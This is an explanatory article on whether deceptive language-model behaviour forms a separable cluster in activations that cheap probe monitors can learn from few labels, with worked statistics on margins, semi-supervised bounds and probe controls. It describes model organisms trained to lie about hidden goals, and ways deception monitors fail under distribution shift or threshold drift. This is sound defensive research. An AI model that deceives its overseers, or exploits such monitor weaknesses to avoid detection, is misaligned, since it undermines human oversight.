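# Does deceptive behavior in AI models form a separable cluster that monitors can learn cheaply?

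## What would it mean for deception to form a cluster?

Deception detection is the task of telling when a language model is misleading the people or programs it deals with. This is usually done with a monitor, a system that scores another model's behavior to flag some of it for action or review. Some monitors are language models that work from the transcript. Others work from the monitored model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or fragment of a word) it reads or writes.

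An activation monitor learns from examples that someone has to label as honest or deceptive. If honest and deceptive behavior fell into separate groups, a few labels could identify each group, and the rest of the training data could go unlabeled. This is known as the cluster assumption in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. The assumption is that points in the same dense region of the data share a label. Experiments can test whether deception satisfies it, but researchers must first specify what the points are, what the labels mean and which of several similar claims they are testing.

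### From activations to a score

A vector of several thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, just as two coordinates specify a point on a map. The nine models in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) have activation vectors of 2,048 to 8,192 numbers. A model produces one such vector for every token at every layer, so a 500-token reply from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight Meta model with 80 layers, gives 40,000 points. Researchers usually reduce a whole transcript to a single point by choosing one layer or a few, then taking either the last token or an average over all tokens.

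A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these points. The simplest sort is linear. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, sums the products (this is a dot product) and adds a constant:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w the list of weights, b the constant and s the score. If s exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the transcript. For example, with only three dimensions, if h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, 1) and b = 0, then s = 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, and a threshold of 2 would flag the transcript. The threshold defines a flat boundary through the activation space, and w is perpendicular to it.

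Training a linear probe means choosing w and b. *Beyond Liars' Bench* includes one of the simplest methods, which sets w to the difference between the average deceptive point and the average honest point. Logistic regression, the more common method, adjusts the weights step by step to raise the scores of deceptive examples and lower those of honest ones.

Probes need very little computation, which explains much of the interest in them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe that averages over tokens needs about 8,192 operations per token, while a second copy of the model processing the same transcript needs about 140 billion, or some 17 million times as many. The probe's figure leaves out computing the activations, because anyone running the monitored model already has to compute them to produce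 its reply. A second model has to process the text from the start, which can double the cost of a service, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out. The probes in that paper, which look for requests for help with cyberattacks, performed about as well as prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

These figures cover running a finished monitor but exclude the cost of its labels. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to find high-stakes conversations. Their labels were cheap because OpenAI's GPT-4o could judge the stakes from the text, but deception is much harder to label.

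### Lies, deception and honest errors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional account of a lie: a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Research on lie detectors for language models often drops the intention requirement, so that a lie, or knowing falsehood, is any statement a model makes while believing it to be false. Deception is behavior meant to produce a false belief in someone, with or without a lie. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes.

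The three come apart in ordinary human cases:

- **Lie.** In a Sartre story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else. By chance the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied, although what he said was true.
- **Deception without a lie.** A Mr. Bronston, asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, and it hid the fact that he had had personal accounts as well.
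- **Honest error.** A politician announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The enemy has none, but the politician believes the announcement.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses the Bronston case to argue that a lie detector is not yet a deception detector. Berger trained a probe on true and false statements and ran it on Llama-3.1-8B. When given statements without surrounding dialogue, the probe flagged 84% of lies, 54% of misleading truths and 23% of honest answers. So evidence that lies form a cluster would not show that deception does.

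The words alone don't determine the label in any of these cases. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex, without any belief about the sky's color.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a case in which the text doesn't reveal which model is lying. They used two model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show an unwanted behavior so that they can test detectors on it. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it, so only that one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe on the activations distinguished the two models almost perfectly.

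What it means for a model to believe something is open to dispute. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a pragmatic definition, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence. The transcript may contain the fact that the model goes on to deny, for instance in a tool's output. The model may give one answer when nothing pushes it and a different one under pressure. Or the model may have needed the belief to do well in training. Evidence in the transcript takes much less work to use, because the label then holds for any competent model that reads the same text, while the other two kinds require new work for each model. The team therefore built its training set of 163,016 transcripts around falsehoods that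 the context exposes.

Even careful questioning can mislead researchers about whether a model is lying. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. But in role-play scenarios from a standard honesty test, simply asking the model to stop role-playing nearly always got it to state its real identity again. The Qwen instruction may well have changed what the model believed. If so, a researcher who labels "I am Qwen" as a lie is mistaking an honest error for deception. Similar doubts apply to many model organisms.

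### Separable, clustered, stable

Even if the labels are right, the claim that honesty and deception "look different inside the model" can mean three things, and a result that supports one may not be evidence for or against the others.

*Linear separability* means that a flat boundary can separate all the deceptive points from all the honest ones. A *density gap* is a region with few or no data points between two clusters. The cluster assumption helps here only if the gap also separates honest points from deceptive ones. *Stability* means that the boundary found in one setting still divides the classes in another, such as on new topics or in a long coding task instead of a quiz. Researchers use "distribution shift" for the difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it is used on, and "transfer" for its performance on the new data.

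Suppose a thousand dots are scattered evenly across a sheet of paper. Those left of a vertical line down the middle are blue for honest, and those to the right are red for deceptive. The two classes are perfectly separable, but there is no density gap between them. Without the colors, the sheet would look the same everywhere, and nothing would indicate that the dividing line was vertical rather than horizontal or diagonal.

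In the next example, the dots form two tight round clouds with blank paper between them, the honest cloud three inches left of center and the deceptive cloud three inches right. A vertical line through the center separates them, and a person who had never seen the colors could draw it. These dots are a model's answers to quiz questions. When the same model writes sales reports, both clouds lie three inches right of center, the honest one near the bottom of the sheet and the deceptive one near the top. The clouds are still separable and still have a gap between them, but they are not stable across settings, because the gap now runs horizontally and the old vertical line puts every dot on the deceptive side.

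Rigollet, in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, defines the idea precisely. For a chosen density level λ, the parts of the space where the data are at least that dense form connected pieces, like islands above a waterline. The cluster assumption holds at level λ if the more likely label is the same throughout each island. The two clouds meet this condition, but the evenly covered sheet does not, because it is one island with both colors on it. The definition allows deception to occupy more than one island and does not require a flat boundary. For example, a ring of deceptive points around an honest core would satisfy the assumption, although no straight line could separate the two.

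A closely related idea, low-density separation, is that the boundary between classes should run through a region with few data points. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (2015) treats this as equivalent to the cluster assumption, while *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes it as a specific instance of that assumption that can lead to different algorithms. Either way, the practical advice is to put the boundary where the data is sparsest. One common way to do this is to maximize the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest data point. The margin also appears in guarantees about a classifier's errors.

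The density gap is the property that affects the cost of labeling. Rigollet's procedure finds clusters in unlabeled data, then labels each cluster by a majority vote of the few labeled points in it. Suppose an operator has 100,000 unlabeled transcripts that fall into two clusters, one honest and one deceptive, and pays experts to label five transcripts from each. Even if the experts independently get one label in ten wrong, the majority vote mislabels a cluster less than 1% of the time. Ten labels are therefore enough to classify all 100,000 transcripts reliably, and theorems make such savings precise. If the transcripts are instead spread evenly, with no gap, the unlabeled ones don't show where the boundary is, and the operator has to find it from labels alone.

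The stability of the boundary between honest and deceptive behavior determines how often the operator has to label new examples. A boundary that moves between settings is less of a burden if a gap separates the two clusters in each one, because the operator could find the new clusters and label another ten examples. Without a gap, the operator has to start labeling from scratch in each new setting.

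Even where a gap exists between clouds of activations, it may reflect the topic or language of the conversations rather than honesty. Deception may also be too rare to form a visible cloud in ordinary traffic. If one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, the operator's 100,000 transcripts contain about ten deceptive ones.

### Measuring a detector

Studies in this area often report two measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of deceptive examples a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of honest ones.

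For example, a monitor might score four deceptive transcripts 9, 7, 6 and 2, and five honest ones 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1. The deceptive transcript scores higher in 14 of the 20 possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.70. A threshold of 5.5 flags three of the four deceptive transcripts and one of the five honest ones, which gives 75% recall at a 20% false-positive rate. If the operator can tolerate no false positives, the threshold has to rise above 8, and recall drops to 25%.

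A monitor can therefore have a high AUROC and still miss most cases at a low false-positive rate. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained to spot high-stakes conversations averaged an AUROC of about 0.92, yet the best of them caught only 43% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The false-positive rate has to be low because honest transcripts far outnumber deceptive ones. If 100 of a million transcripts were deceptive, a monitor with those rates would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

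AUROC also doesn't depend on where the threshold sits. If both clouds on the sheet shifted equally to the right, every deceptive point would still outscore every honest one and the AUROC would stay at 1, but the old threshold might flag everything. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) reports a milder case with probes for harmful responses. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.982, against at least 0.995 for monitors that read the text. But its threshold, set to flag 1% of safe responses, flagged 3.9% of them on the test data.

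If the two clouds traded places, the result would be an inversion, in which the detector ranks honest examples as more deceptive than deceptive ones and its AUROC falls below 0.5. Reversing the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70, but the operator needs labels from the new setting to know that the scores should be reversed.

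## How many labels does the cluster assumption save?

Rigollet states the cluster assumption mathematically to calculate how many labels it saves. Let p(x) be the density of the unlabeled data at a point x in activation space, and let η(x) be the probability that a transcript at x is deceptive. The islands T₁, T₂ and so on are the separate regions where p(x) is at least λ, the waterline. The best possible classifier flags every point where η(x) is at least 1/2, and the assumption is that this classifier gives the same answer at every point within an island.

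The assumption covers only the dense pieces. Unlabeled data don't help elsewhere, and Rigollet suggests classifying those points from labels alone or declining to classify them. Lowering the density threshold λ brings more points under the assumption but also joins pieces together, which makes the assumption harder to satisfy. Rigollet leaves the choice of λ to the user, because choosing it from the data would use up labels and give much weaker guarantees. A piece can also contain both honest and deceptive points. If every point in it has a 40% chance of being deceptive, the piece still satisfies the assumption, because "honest" is the better answer throughout.

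### Why the error falls so quickly

A classifier's excess error is how much its error rate exceeds that of the best classifier. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020), a survey of the theory, reports that the standard guarantee without special assumptions is that excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. At that rate, halving the excess error takes four times as many labels. Under the cluster assumption, excess error can fall exponentially, so that each additional batch of labels of a fixed size halves it.

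An early result of this kind comes from Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*. In their model, each example is deceptive with probability q, and its position then follows a density f₁ if it is deceptive and f₀ if it is honest. The unlabeled data follow a mixture of the two densities. Castelli and Cover assume that this mixture can be split into its components in only one way, and that the operator has unlimited unlabeled data with which to do so. The labels then have to settle only which component is which. In Mey and Loog's statement of the result, the excess error for large n is at most roughly

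(2√(q(1 − q)) · ∫√(f₁(x) f₀(x)) dx)ⁿ

The integral measures how much the two densities overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no points in common. If the classes are equal in size and the integral is one half, each label halves the bound. If the densities don't overlap, one label is enough because, under the model, the other component has the opposite label.

Rigollet allows any number of clusters, of almost any shape, and doesn't assume that their labels differ. The proof follows the majority vote in each cluster. For cluster T_j, score +1 for each deceptive label, −1 for each honest label and 0 for each label that falls outside the cluster. Over n random labels, the average score has an expected size of

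δ_j = ∫ |2η(x) − 1| p(x) dx, taken over T_j

If the cluster holds a share a of the data and a fraction r of its labels are in the minority, δ_j is a(1 − 2r). The vote goes wrong only if the average misses its expected value by δ_j or more. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray, puts the probability of this at no more than 2 exp(−nδ_j²/2). Weighting each cluster by the cost of mislabeling it gives Rigollet's theorem, in which the excess error inside the clusters is at most

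2 Σ δ_j exp(−nδ_j²/2)

For two pure clusters of equal size, each δ_j is 0.5 and the bound is 2 exp(−n/8), so 43 random labels bring it below 1%. In practice fewer are enough, because a pure cluster needs only one label, and after eight random labels the chance that either cluster still has none is 0.8%.

These figures assume that the operator already knows where the clusters are. If the operator has to estimate them from m unlabeled points, Rigollet's bound gains a second term that shrinks only as a power of m. Mey and Loog point out that the unlabeled sample must therefore grow exponentially with the labeled one to preserve the exponential rate. The clusters must also be a minimum distance apart and have no arbitrarily thin necks.

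### Impure clusters

An operator who has found two pure clusters can pick one transcript from each and finish with two labels. Suppose instead that each label in a cluster has an independent chance r of being wrong. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a majority of k votes is wrong by

exp(−2k(1/2 − r)²)

When r is 10%, this is exp(−0.32k), which falls below 1% at 15 votes. The inequality overestimates the votes needed here, since five per cluster were already enough in the earlier example. The number given by the formula rises steeply as a cluster approaches an even split, reaching 58 votes when 30% of the labels are wrong and 231 when 40% are.

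The calculation depends on the experts making mistakes independently. If every expert mistakes a certain kind of role-play for lying, collecting more votes will not correct the error.

A cluster can also contain a real mix of honest and deceptive transcripts. If 10% of its transcripts belong to the other class, the vote will find the right majority, but the monitor will still misclassify that 10%, however many labels the operator buys. This matters most when deception is rare. Suppose a million transcripts form two clusters, one with 1,000 transcripts that are all deceptive and one with 999,000 that are 99.9% honest. The cluster assumption holds, but a monitor that labels both clusters correctly will miss the 999 deceptive transcripts in the honest cluster, which are about half of all the deceptive ones.

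### When the deceptive cluster is rare

Random labeling takes many labels when one cluster is small. If a pure deceptive cluster holds 0.1% of the data, the chance that n random labels all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% only at about 3,000 labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives a target of 15 votes from the cluster, and collecting them would take about 15,000 random labels on average.

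Rigollet's bound gives a far higher figure. With δ_j = 0.001, reducing the bound on the chance of mislabeling the cluster to 5% takes about 7.4 million labels. Most of the difference comes from looseness in Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how rarely a random label falls in the cluster. The theorem also concerns overall error, which is a poor measure of a monitor because one that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.1% on these data.

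The large saving, from 3,000 labels to two, comes from finding the small cluster before labeling anything. In Castelli and Cover's model, the operator could even label one ordinary transcript as honest and infer that the small cluster is deceptive. In real traffic that inference could be wrong, because a small cluster might consist of conversations in Finnish. If there are 500 small clusters, the operator has to label at least one transcript from each.

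Finding the cluster without labels requires a visible dip in density, and good separation doesn't guarantee one. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gives the example of two bell curves of equal size whose means are two standard deviations apart. The best threshold lies halfway between the means and classifies 84% of points correctly, and the underlying score has an AUROC of 0.92. But the combined data form a single hump that is densest exactly at that threshold, so a method that puts the boundary where the data are sparsest would miss it.

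The dip is even harder to see when one class is rare. For bell curves of equal size, a dip appears once the means are more than two standard deviations apart. If one curve holds only 0.1% of the data, the means must be about 4.7 standard deviations apart. At a distance of 4.5, the AUROC is above 0.999, but the unlabeled data still show one hump with a slightly heavy tail. A nearly perfect AUROC in a balanced test is therefore no evidence that an operator could find the deceptive cluster in ordinary traffic.

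Even when the density does dip between the two classes, the lowest point may not be the best place for the boundary. In another of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, one bell curve is wider than the other, and a boundary at the point of lowest density produces about a quarter more errors than the best threshold. In their most extreme case, it produces twice as many.

### How wide the gap has to be

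Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, work out when a gap between clusters is useful. Their method estimates the density from the unlabeled points, then puts two points in the same cluster if a chain of closely spaced unlabeled points connects them and the density changes little along the chain. This works only if the gap is wider than the usual spacing between unlabeled points, because otherwise a chain can cross it.

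If m points are spread through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the spacing between them is roughly m^(−1/d). Leaving out constants and logarithms, Singh and colleagues find that unlabeled data help with separated clusters when the gap γ satisfies

m^(−1/d) < γ < n^(−1/d)

Unlabeled data don't help if the gap is narrower than this range, because even the unlabeled sample can't reveal it. If the gap is wider, the n labeled points are dense enough to reveal it, so adding unlabeled data doesn't make the error fall at a faster rate. Within the range, the benefit can be very large. The error of a classifier given the clusters can fall exponentially, while without unlabeled data the worst-case error falls no faster than n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving n^(−1/d) takes 1,024 times as many labels.

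The following figures apply the spacing formula to 100 labeled and a million unlabeled points.

| Dimensions | Spacing of 100 labeled points | Spacing of 1,000,000 unlabeled points | Points needed for a spacing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.871 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 8,192 | 0.9994 | 0.9983 | 10⁸¹⁹² |

The last row has as many dimensions as the activation vectors of Llama-3.3-70B. With that many dimensions, the useful range almost disappears, and no possible collection of transcripts could resolve a gap of 0.1.

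These are worst-case figures for clusters of nearly any shape. Two compact, round clusters that are far apart would be much easier to find, because an operator who assumes that shape needs to estimate only their centers and widths. But Singh and colleagues also assume that the density drops suddenly to zero at each cluster's edge, and activations may instead thin out gradually.

The idea is more promising if the data have a low effective dimension, meaning that they lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is still a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. If activations lay near a three-dimensional surface and the gap still existed there, the first row of the table would apply. Mey and Loog describe a 2013 result by Azizyan and colleagues that quantifies the benefit for predicting a continuous quantity.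 For an effective dimension of two in a space of 8,192, their semi-supervised method has an error bound proportional to n^(−1/2). Purely supervised methods can do no better than n^(−2/8191) in the worst case over a specially constructed family of data distributions.

Low dimension alone doesn't save labels, though. Lafferty and Wasserman, whose work Mey and Loog also cover, show that a supervised method can adapt to a low-dimensional surface without being told where it is. Saving labels also requires that they change little within the dense parts of the surface.

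An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, can reduce the number of dimensions. *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (Epstein and Meir, 2019) shows that if the network reconstructs new data accurately, the compressed data must keep most pairs of distant points apart. An operator can therefore trade some of the gap's width for far fewer dimensions, which improves the bound of Singh and colleagues. However, training an autoencoder to reconstruct its input favors preserving whatever varies most. If topic and writing style account for most of the variation in activations, the network could lose a narrow gap between honest and deceptive transcripts with little increase in reconstruction error.

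### What happens without an assumption about labels

All of these savings require a connection between the density of the data and their labels. Ben-David and colleagues study what savings remain without that connection. They give the learner the exact distribution of the unlabeled data, which favors semi-supervised learning.

In the simplest case, each example has a single score, and every example above some threshold is deceptive. The threshold must lie between the highest-scoring example labeled honest and the lowest-scoring example labeled deceptive. A simple supervised method puts its boundary at one end of that interval. A learner that knows the density of the scores can put the boundary where half the interval's data falls on each side, which halves the worst possible error. To be 95% sure of an error below 1%, the supervised method needs at most 300 labels, and the learner that knows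 the density needs at most 185. As the required confidence rises, the ratio between these two limits approaches two.

The shape of the data makes no difference to this result. Ben-David and colleagues imagine stretching the line like rubber, which can turn any smooth distribution, even one with two obvious clusters, into an even spread. Stretching keeps the points in the same order, so a threshold remains a threshold. Visible clusters therefore save no more labels than an even spread does if the true threshold might lie anywhere.

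They conjectured that the saving is at most a constant factor for any given class of classifiers. Mey and Loog report several later results. Darnstädt and colleagues confirmed a version of the conjecture for noise-free labels and classes with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way). They showed that the saving is at most on the order of the VC dimension times a logarithmic term, provided that the supervised method is allowed twice the error. A linear probe on 8,192 numbers has a VC dimension of 8,193, so this limit alone doesn't rule out a saving of several thousandfold. Golovnev and colleagues found a class for which the saving does grow with the VC dimension, but each classifier in it reads only one coordinate and is not a general linear probe.

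The conjecture is false for classes with an infinite VC dimension. Darnstädt and colleagues, and later Globerson and colleagues, constructed problems that a semi-supervised method can learn but no supervised method can. Their constructions rely on carefully matching the classifiers to the possible data distributions. In an example from *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019), the density completely determines the best classifier, so the learner needs no labels. But Golovnev and colleagues show that if any labeling of a finite set of points is possible, even the constant-factor advantage disappears, again allowing the supervised method some extra error.

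The cluster assumption connects labels to the structure of the data, but it doesn't by itself guarantee exponential savings. Under Rigollet's version, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that the saving is at most a factor of d, the number of dimensions. Their calculation includes clusters split almost evenly between the two classes, where even a learner that knows the clusters needs many labels to identify the majority. The exponential rate applies when every cluster has a clear majority. For deception detection, the practical case for needing few labels therefore depends on whether activations form clusters and how one-sided those clusters are. Theory can't settle either question.

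### Checking the assumption with a few labels

An operator can test one of these facts with few labels. In *Active Property Testing*, Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011) study tests in which the operator has many unlabeled examples and chooses which ones to label. To test the cluster assumption, the operator picks a random transcript, then a second random transcript from the same cluster, and has both labeled. The operator repeats this with new pairs and rejects the assumption if the two labels in any pair differ.

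Suppose a share ε of all transcripts belong to the minority class of their own cluster. The first transcript in a pair is one of these with probability ε, and in that case the second, drawn from the same cluster, has at least an even chance of having a different label, so each pair disagrees with probability at least ε/2. If ε is 10%, then 59 pairs, or 118 labels, give at least a 95% chance of a disagreement, however many clusters there are. If the operator instead chose transcripts to label at random, they would have to wait for two to land in the same small cluster, and Balcan and colleagues show that the number of labels needed then grows with the square root of the number of clusters.

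The test needs a set of clusters to start from and an unlabeled sample proportional to the number of clusters divided by ε. Balcan and colleagues have another test that needs no clusters and checks directly for a gap of width γ between the two classes. It also needs few labels, but its unlabeled sample grows as 1/γ^(2d), where d is the number of dimensions. For a gap of 0.1 in ten dimensions, that is 10²⁰ points, before accounting for ε.

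The test would need some changes for deception data because it rejects after one disagreement, and experts who are wrong 10% of the time will disagree on 18% of pairs even when the clusters are pure. The operator could measure this background rate by having two experts label the same transcript, then compare it with the rate for two transcripts from the same cluster. If the clusters were 10% impure, the same-cluster rate would be about 30%, and a hundred pairs would usually be enough to tell the difference.

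The rarity of deception is a harder problem. If all the traffic forms one cluster and 0.1% of it is deceptive, a pair disagrees about 0.2% of the time. The operator would need about 1,500 pairs, or 3,000 labels, for a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement, as many labels as it takes to find a deceptive transcript by random labeling. With a shorter test, the cluster would probably pass even though it mixes deceptive transcripts with honest ones and so doesn't help find them. Adding known deceptive transcripts to the pool would make the test more sensitive, but the artificial mixture could have a dip that ordinary traffic lacks.

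An operator can also pass the test by dividing the data too finely. If every transcript is its own cluster, all clusters are pure and the assumption holds trivially. The check takes the same number of labels however many clusters there are, but using the clusters takes at least one label for each.

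## What does a margin guarantee, and when is separability trivial?

Unlabeled data can reduce the number of labels a linear probe needs, and so can a wide gap between honest and deceptive activations. With such a gap, the probe can learn the boundary from labeled examples alone, and the number it needs depends on the width of the gap, not on the number of dimensions. The classic result of this kind concerns the perceptron, a linear classifier that Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957.

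### Novikoff's mistake bound

A perceptron processes labeled examples one at a time, with y = +1 for a deceptive transcript and y = −1 for an honest one. The weight on an extra coordinate, which has the same value in every vector, replaces the probe's constant b. The weights w start at zero. When the sign of w · h doesn't match y, the perceptron adds yh to w, which moves that transcript's score toward the correct sign. Otherwise w doesn't change.

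Suppose every activation vector has length at most R, and some flat boundary separates the two classes with margin γ. Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof. Let v be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, so that y(v · h) is at least γ for every activation vector h with label y = ±1.

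1. Each mistake adds yh to w, which raises v · w by at least γ. After M mistakes, v · w is at least Mγ.
2. The new squared length of w is ‖w‖² + 2y(w · h) + ‖h‖². On a mistake the middle term is zero or negative, so the squared length grows by at most R². After M mistakes, ‖w‖ is at most R√M.
3. Because v has length 1, v · w can't exceed ‖w‖. So Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore M ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1, a margin of 0.1 allows at most 100 mistakes and a margin of 0.01 at most 10,000. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If the two classes are tight clusters on opposite sides of the origin, the margin γ is nearly as large as R and the perceptron makes only one mistake.

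### From mistakes to errors on new transcripts

The bound counts mistakes, but the perceptron needs a label for every transcript to find out whether it made one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives an argument by Vapnik and Chervonenkis that turns the bound into a number of labels. Take n + 1 labeled transcripts, set one aside, and run the perceptron over the other n until it makes no more mistakes. Then test it on the one set aside, and repeat this for each transcript in turn. If the perceptron never made a mistake on a transcript when it had all n + 1, removing that transcript changes nothing, and the final weights classify it correctly. At most (R/γ)² transcripts can be exceptions, so the expected error on a new transcript is at most the average value of

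(R/γ)² / (n + 1)

The textbook's version has a slightly larger numerator because its perceptron also updates on correct answers that are too close to the boundary. With R = 1, an expected error of 1% takes about 10,000 labels at a margin of 0.1 and about a million at a margin of 0.01. An operator who has already found two pure clusters needs only two labels, one for each cluster.

Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first bound of this kind for large-margin classifiers in general in 1999. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, give a sharp form for the hard-margin support vector machine, which is the linear classifier with the largest possible margin on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

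(C/n) · (R²/γ² + ln(1/δ))

where C is a constant below 648. Here R and γ come from the training sample, so an operator can calculate the bound. With γ/R = 0.1, 95% confidence and C = 648, it drops below 100% only at about 67,000 labels. Actual errors may be far smaller, but for most probe datasets the theorem itself guarantees nothing.

Real data often have a few points inside the margin or on the wrong side. For this case, the bound in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) adds the share of such points to the error, along with a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

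The usual guarantee for linear classifiers depends on the VC dimension, which grows with the number of coordinates. Margin bounds replace it with (R/γ)², which doesn't depend on the number of coordinates (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025). Here γ is the margin and R is the largest norm of any data point. For activations with 8,192 coordinates, (R/γ)² is smaller than the VC dimension if the margin is more than about 1.1% of R.

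All these guarantees require the training and test transcripts to be independent draws from one distribution. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis argument shows why, since it treats the transcript set aside as interchangeable with the others. A probe trained on quiz answers and used on sales reports breaks this condition, and a wide margin on the quiz answers then guarantees nothing about the reports. (Some theorems allow the distribution to shift gradually.)

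### Separating random labels

In high dimensions, a probe can often separate its training examples even if the labels are meaningless. Cover's counting theorem (1965) gives the number of ways to label p points in N dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. If a separating boundary for the existing points can pass through the new point, a slight shift puts that point on either side, and one labeling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can have only one label. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so

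C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

For p points in general position in N dimensions, the number of labelings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "p − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to N − 1. If p is at most N, this equals 2ᵖ, so every labeling is separable. When p = 2N, exactly half of the labelings are separable.

The constant b counts as one more dimension, so N is 3 on a sheet of paper. A straight line can separate any labeling of three points that don't lie on one line, and 14 of the 16 labelings of the four corners of a square. In the other two, diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

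For an 8,192-dimensional activation space, N is 8,193. A probe can separate any labeling of up to 8,193 points in general position, so perfect training accuracy on 2,000 transcripts is not evidence about deception, because the probe would do just as well with random labels. At 16,386 points, half of all labelings are separable, and at 17,000 only about one in a million are. Perfect separation of the 163,016 transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected would therefore be strong evidence of a real pattern.

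Activations may not be in general position. If they lie in a flat subspace, the subspace's dimension replaces N, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) points out. In a 100-dimensional subspace, a linear probe with a constant term could separate half the labelings of 202 points and almost none of the labelings of 2,000. Perfect training accuracy on 2,000 transcripts would then be very unlikely if the labels were unrelated to the activations.

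A thin curved surface that bends through thousands of dimensions can leave a probe with nearly its full capacity to fit random labels. This follows from *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026), which divides low-dimensional data into pieces and shows that half the labelings are separable when the number of data points is twice the smallest dimension that any piece spans. Researchers can check their own data by testing whether the training vectors are linearly independent. If they are, each possible labeling has a probe that fits it.

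### Evidence beyond training accuracy

The simplest check is accuracy on held-out transcripts. A probe trained on coin-toss labels classifies about half of the held-out transcripts correctly, and it has only about a 0.3% chance of scoring at least 60% on 200 balanced examples. Good held-out accuracy therefore shows that activations carry information related to the labels, but that information may be about the scenario, the length of the reply or the wording of the prompt rather than deception.

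*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that shuffles the training labels but not the test labels, which shows whether the held-out result depends on the match between labels and activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a different control to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorizing words. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears, so a probe that memorizes words can do well on new sentences. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

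| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network is much better at learning arbitrary tags, so its accuracy on real parts of speech is weaker evidence that ELMo represents them. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are harder to identify from the second layer.

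To check whether a probe could detect deception just by recognizing scenarios, a researcher could give each scenario a random label, train a probe on some transcripts from every scenario, and test it on the rest. If it predicts the labels correctly, it can recognize scenarios, and a probe trained to detect deception might do so by recognizing the scenarios in which the model usually lied. Testing on scenarios left entirely out of the training data would prevent this.

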